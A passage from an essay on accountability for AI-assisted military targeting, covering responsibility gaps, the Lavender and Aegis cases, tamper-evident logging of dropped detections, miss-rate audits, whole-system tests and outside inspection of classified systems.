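| Object classes and training images | Programme manager | Which people and vehicles the software was never taught to recognise |
| Threshold and culling rule | Whoever approves the settings | The recall they expected, and how they measured it |
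| Areas to watch | Sensor crew's commander | Why nobody looked at the courtyard |
| Interpretation of the imagery | Analyst | What they saw, and what they passed on |
| Order to strike | Commander | Why the evidence on the screen was enough |
| Use of the whole system | Senior official | How many people it misses from camera to screen |

With such a list, investigators who establish that a threshold caused the error would also be able to find out who set it. The list doesn't settle how to divide the blame, and keeping it could become a formality.

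### Whether blame can run out

Some philosophers argue that in certain cases nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias described this *responsibility gap* in 2004. People normally deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee, and the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to do either. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer could not predict the machine's choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing the machine is meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

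This argument applies less to a filter than to a weapon that fires by itself, because a person still chose to strike. But the commander may have had no reason to suspect that anyone was in the courtyard, and the engineer who set the threshold at 0.60 knew nothing about the courtyard.

The argument is much weaker across many strikes. Suppose the system fails to show one civilian in ten, and commanders approve 200 strikes with one civilian near each target.

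200 × 0.10 = 20

Anyone who knows the miss rate can foresee that about 20 civilians will be missing from the screen, though not which ones. The official who approves the system for this use accepts that risk on behalf of the people on the ground. Never having asked for the rate is itself a serious failure. A gap in responsibility may therefore remain for an individual death, but little of it remains for the decision to use the system.

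Defenders of the existing rules point out that commanders remain answerable whatever software they use. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates the weapons it covers to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The camp white paper likewise states that a human must remain the final and sole decision-maker. Fitzgerald replies that such frameworks rest on "illusions of human oversight", because the systems work beyond what people can perceive and speed up the killing. Suchman cites press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 and marked some 37,000 as probable militants. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Lavender uses data about individuals rather than filtering imagery, but the example shows how little checking a human approval can involve.

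Armed forces can hold a commander answerable for a strike without blaming the commander for carelessness, just as a ship's captain may have to explain a grounding and lose the command even if a junior officer misread the chart. Holding the commander answerable is fair only if the commander had some real power over the risk, such as access to the software's miss rate and the right to demand another look. Otherwise the commander becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

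The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. Extending this to software that filters imagery for analysts would let victims' families receive compensation without having to identify a culprit. It would also give governments a financial reason to measure how often the software misses things, although a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

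### When logs are better than memory

Ling, a critic of automated targeting, also gives its defenders one of their best arguments. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, can fire automatically, but it uses simple criteria and records what it does. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, those records showed that the plane had been climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, despite conflicting accounts from the crew. Without them, investigators would have relied much more on the memories of frightened people.

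The ship's commander is responsible for firing Aegis, so the case also shows that automation can coexist with a clear chain of command. But the records didn't ensure accountability. By Ling's account, the United States paid compensation without accepting responsibility.

Aegis recorded an aircraft that it had detected. An equally useful record is harder to keep for a wide-area filter, because the most important fact may be that the filter detected nothing.

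Going back to manual analysis wouldn't fix accountability, because human-only systems also have a poor record. Suchman cites the journalist Azmat Khan, whose team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. Khan found repeated failures to detect civilians, investigate on the ground, learn lessons or hold anyone accountable.

### Which remedies would help most

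Logging dropped detections is the least demanding remedy because it takes so little storage, and it would settle cases like the courtyard. The log must be protected from later editing to be credible. The aircraft could add a digital fingerprint to each block of records, calculated partly from the previous block, so that changing an entry would leave fingerprints that no longer match. An office outside the chain of command could keep a copy of the fingerprints.

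Raw imagery takes far more space, but investigators may not need every frame. Downey cites an estimate that a ten-hour Gorgon Stare mission generates 65 trillion pixels, which matches 1.8 billion pixels captured once a second. At one byte per pixel and with tenfold compression, that is

65 trillion ÷ 10 = 6.5 terabytes

which fits on one ordinary hard drive. One frame a second is enough to show that someone was standing in a courtyard, although it is less useful for tracking a car through traffic.

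Keeping the imagery lets investigators find a missed victim, but it also lets an intelligence agency trace everyone else in the city, which is what Downey objects to. A reasonable compromise is to delete most footage on schedule, preserve the hours before each strike, and give the archive to investigators instead of the unit that flew the mission.

Audits of unflagged imagery, using random samples like those described earlier, can estimate the miss rate that commanders need, provided that the samples come from the kinds of places the force strikes. A clean result is less reassuring than it sounds. If the software really missed 1 percent of people, a sample of 300 would still contain no misses about 5 percent of the time, because

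0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the software misses none of 300 people, auditors can claim that its miss rate is below roughly 1 percent. If they check only 30 people and find no misses, they can claim only that the rate is below about 10 percent. The auditors should also report results separately for children, people in shade and people standing still, because a good average can hide a very bad rate for one group. They can't count people the camera failed to show, such as those under trees.

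Tests of the whole system can cover that gap. On a training range, volunteers carrying satellite trackers could walk, sit, dig and shelter under trees while a crew and analysts work as on a real mission. The trackers would show where everyone was, and evaluators could count how many of the volunteers appeared on the analyst's screen and in the report to the commander. Of the four remedies, only this one measures the sensor, software and staff together before anyone is at risk. The force would also need audits in the field, because a range is much simpler than a city at war.

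If there is only enough money or attention for two of these measures, the log and the whole-system test are probably the best pair. The log helps explain a particular strike, and the test gives commanders a miss rate before they order a strike.

### Who could check from outside

None of these records helps much if only the unit responsible for the strike can read them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls national-security AI a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name, because the software is hard to understand and the agencies that use it work in secret. The usual checks, such as congressional committees, courts and inspectors general, struggle with both problems. Deeks looks for ways to strengthen those checks inside the secret system, which seems more realistic than hoping for full publication. An inspector with a security clearance could read the log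 and test results, then publish a short finding on whether the software had detected the victim, without revealing the threshold.

The inspector would need technical staff and the power to order a rerun. The programme office could report that the detector had 89 percent recall without disclosing that the figure applied only to moving vehicles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, holds that decision-support software should help people make legal judgments and must not replace them. It has also warned that such systems can speed up decisions until people have no time to question the output. A commander could address this concern by setting a minimum review time or limiting the number of targets per shift. Both are easy to audit from timestamps, but even a slow review can miss what the software filtered out.

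In a 2020 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes between predicting what a military AI system will do and understanding why it does it. A commander using a wide-area filter mainly needs tests that reliably predict how many people it will miss in a given place, and can do without an account of every neural-network score. An investigator looking into one person's death needs logs that show what happened to that person's detection. An outside examiner who inspects only the tests or only the logs will therefore leave one of these needs unmet.

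Inspectors also need authority over every agency that uses the imagery. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. Congress would have to pass a statute for a logging rule to cover strikes by both.
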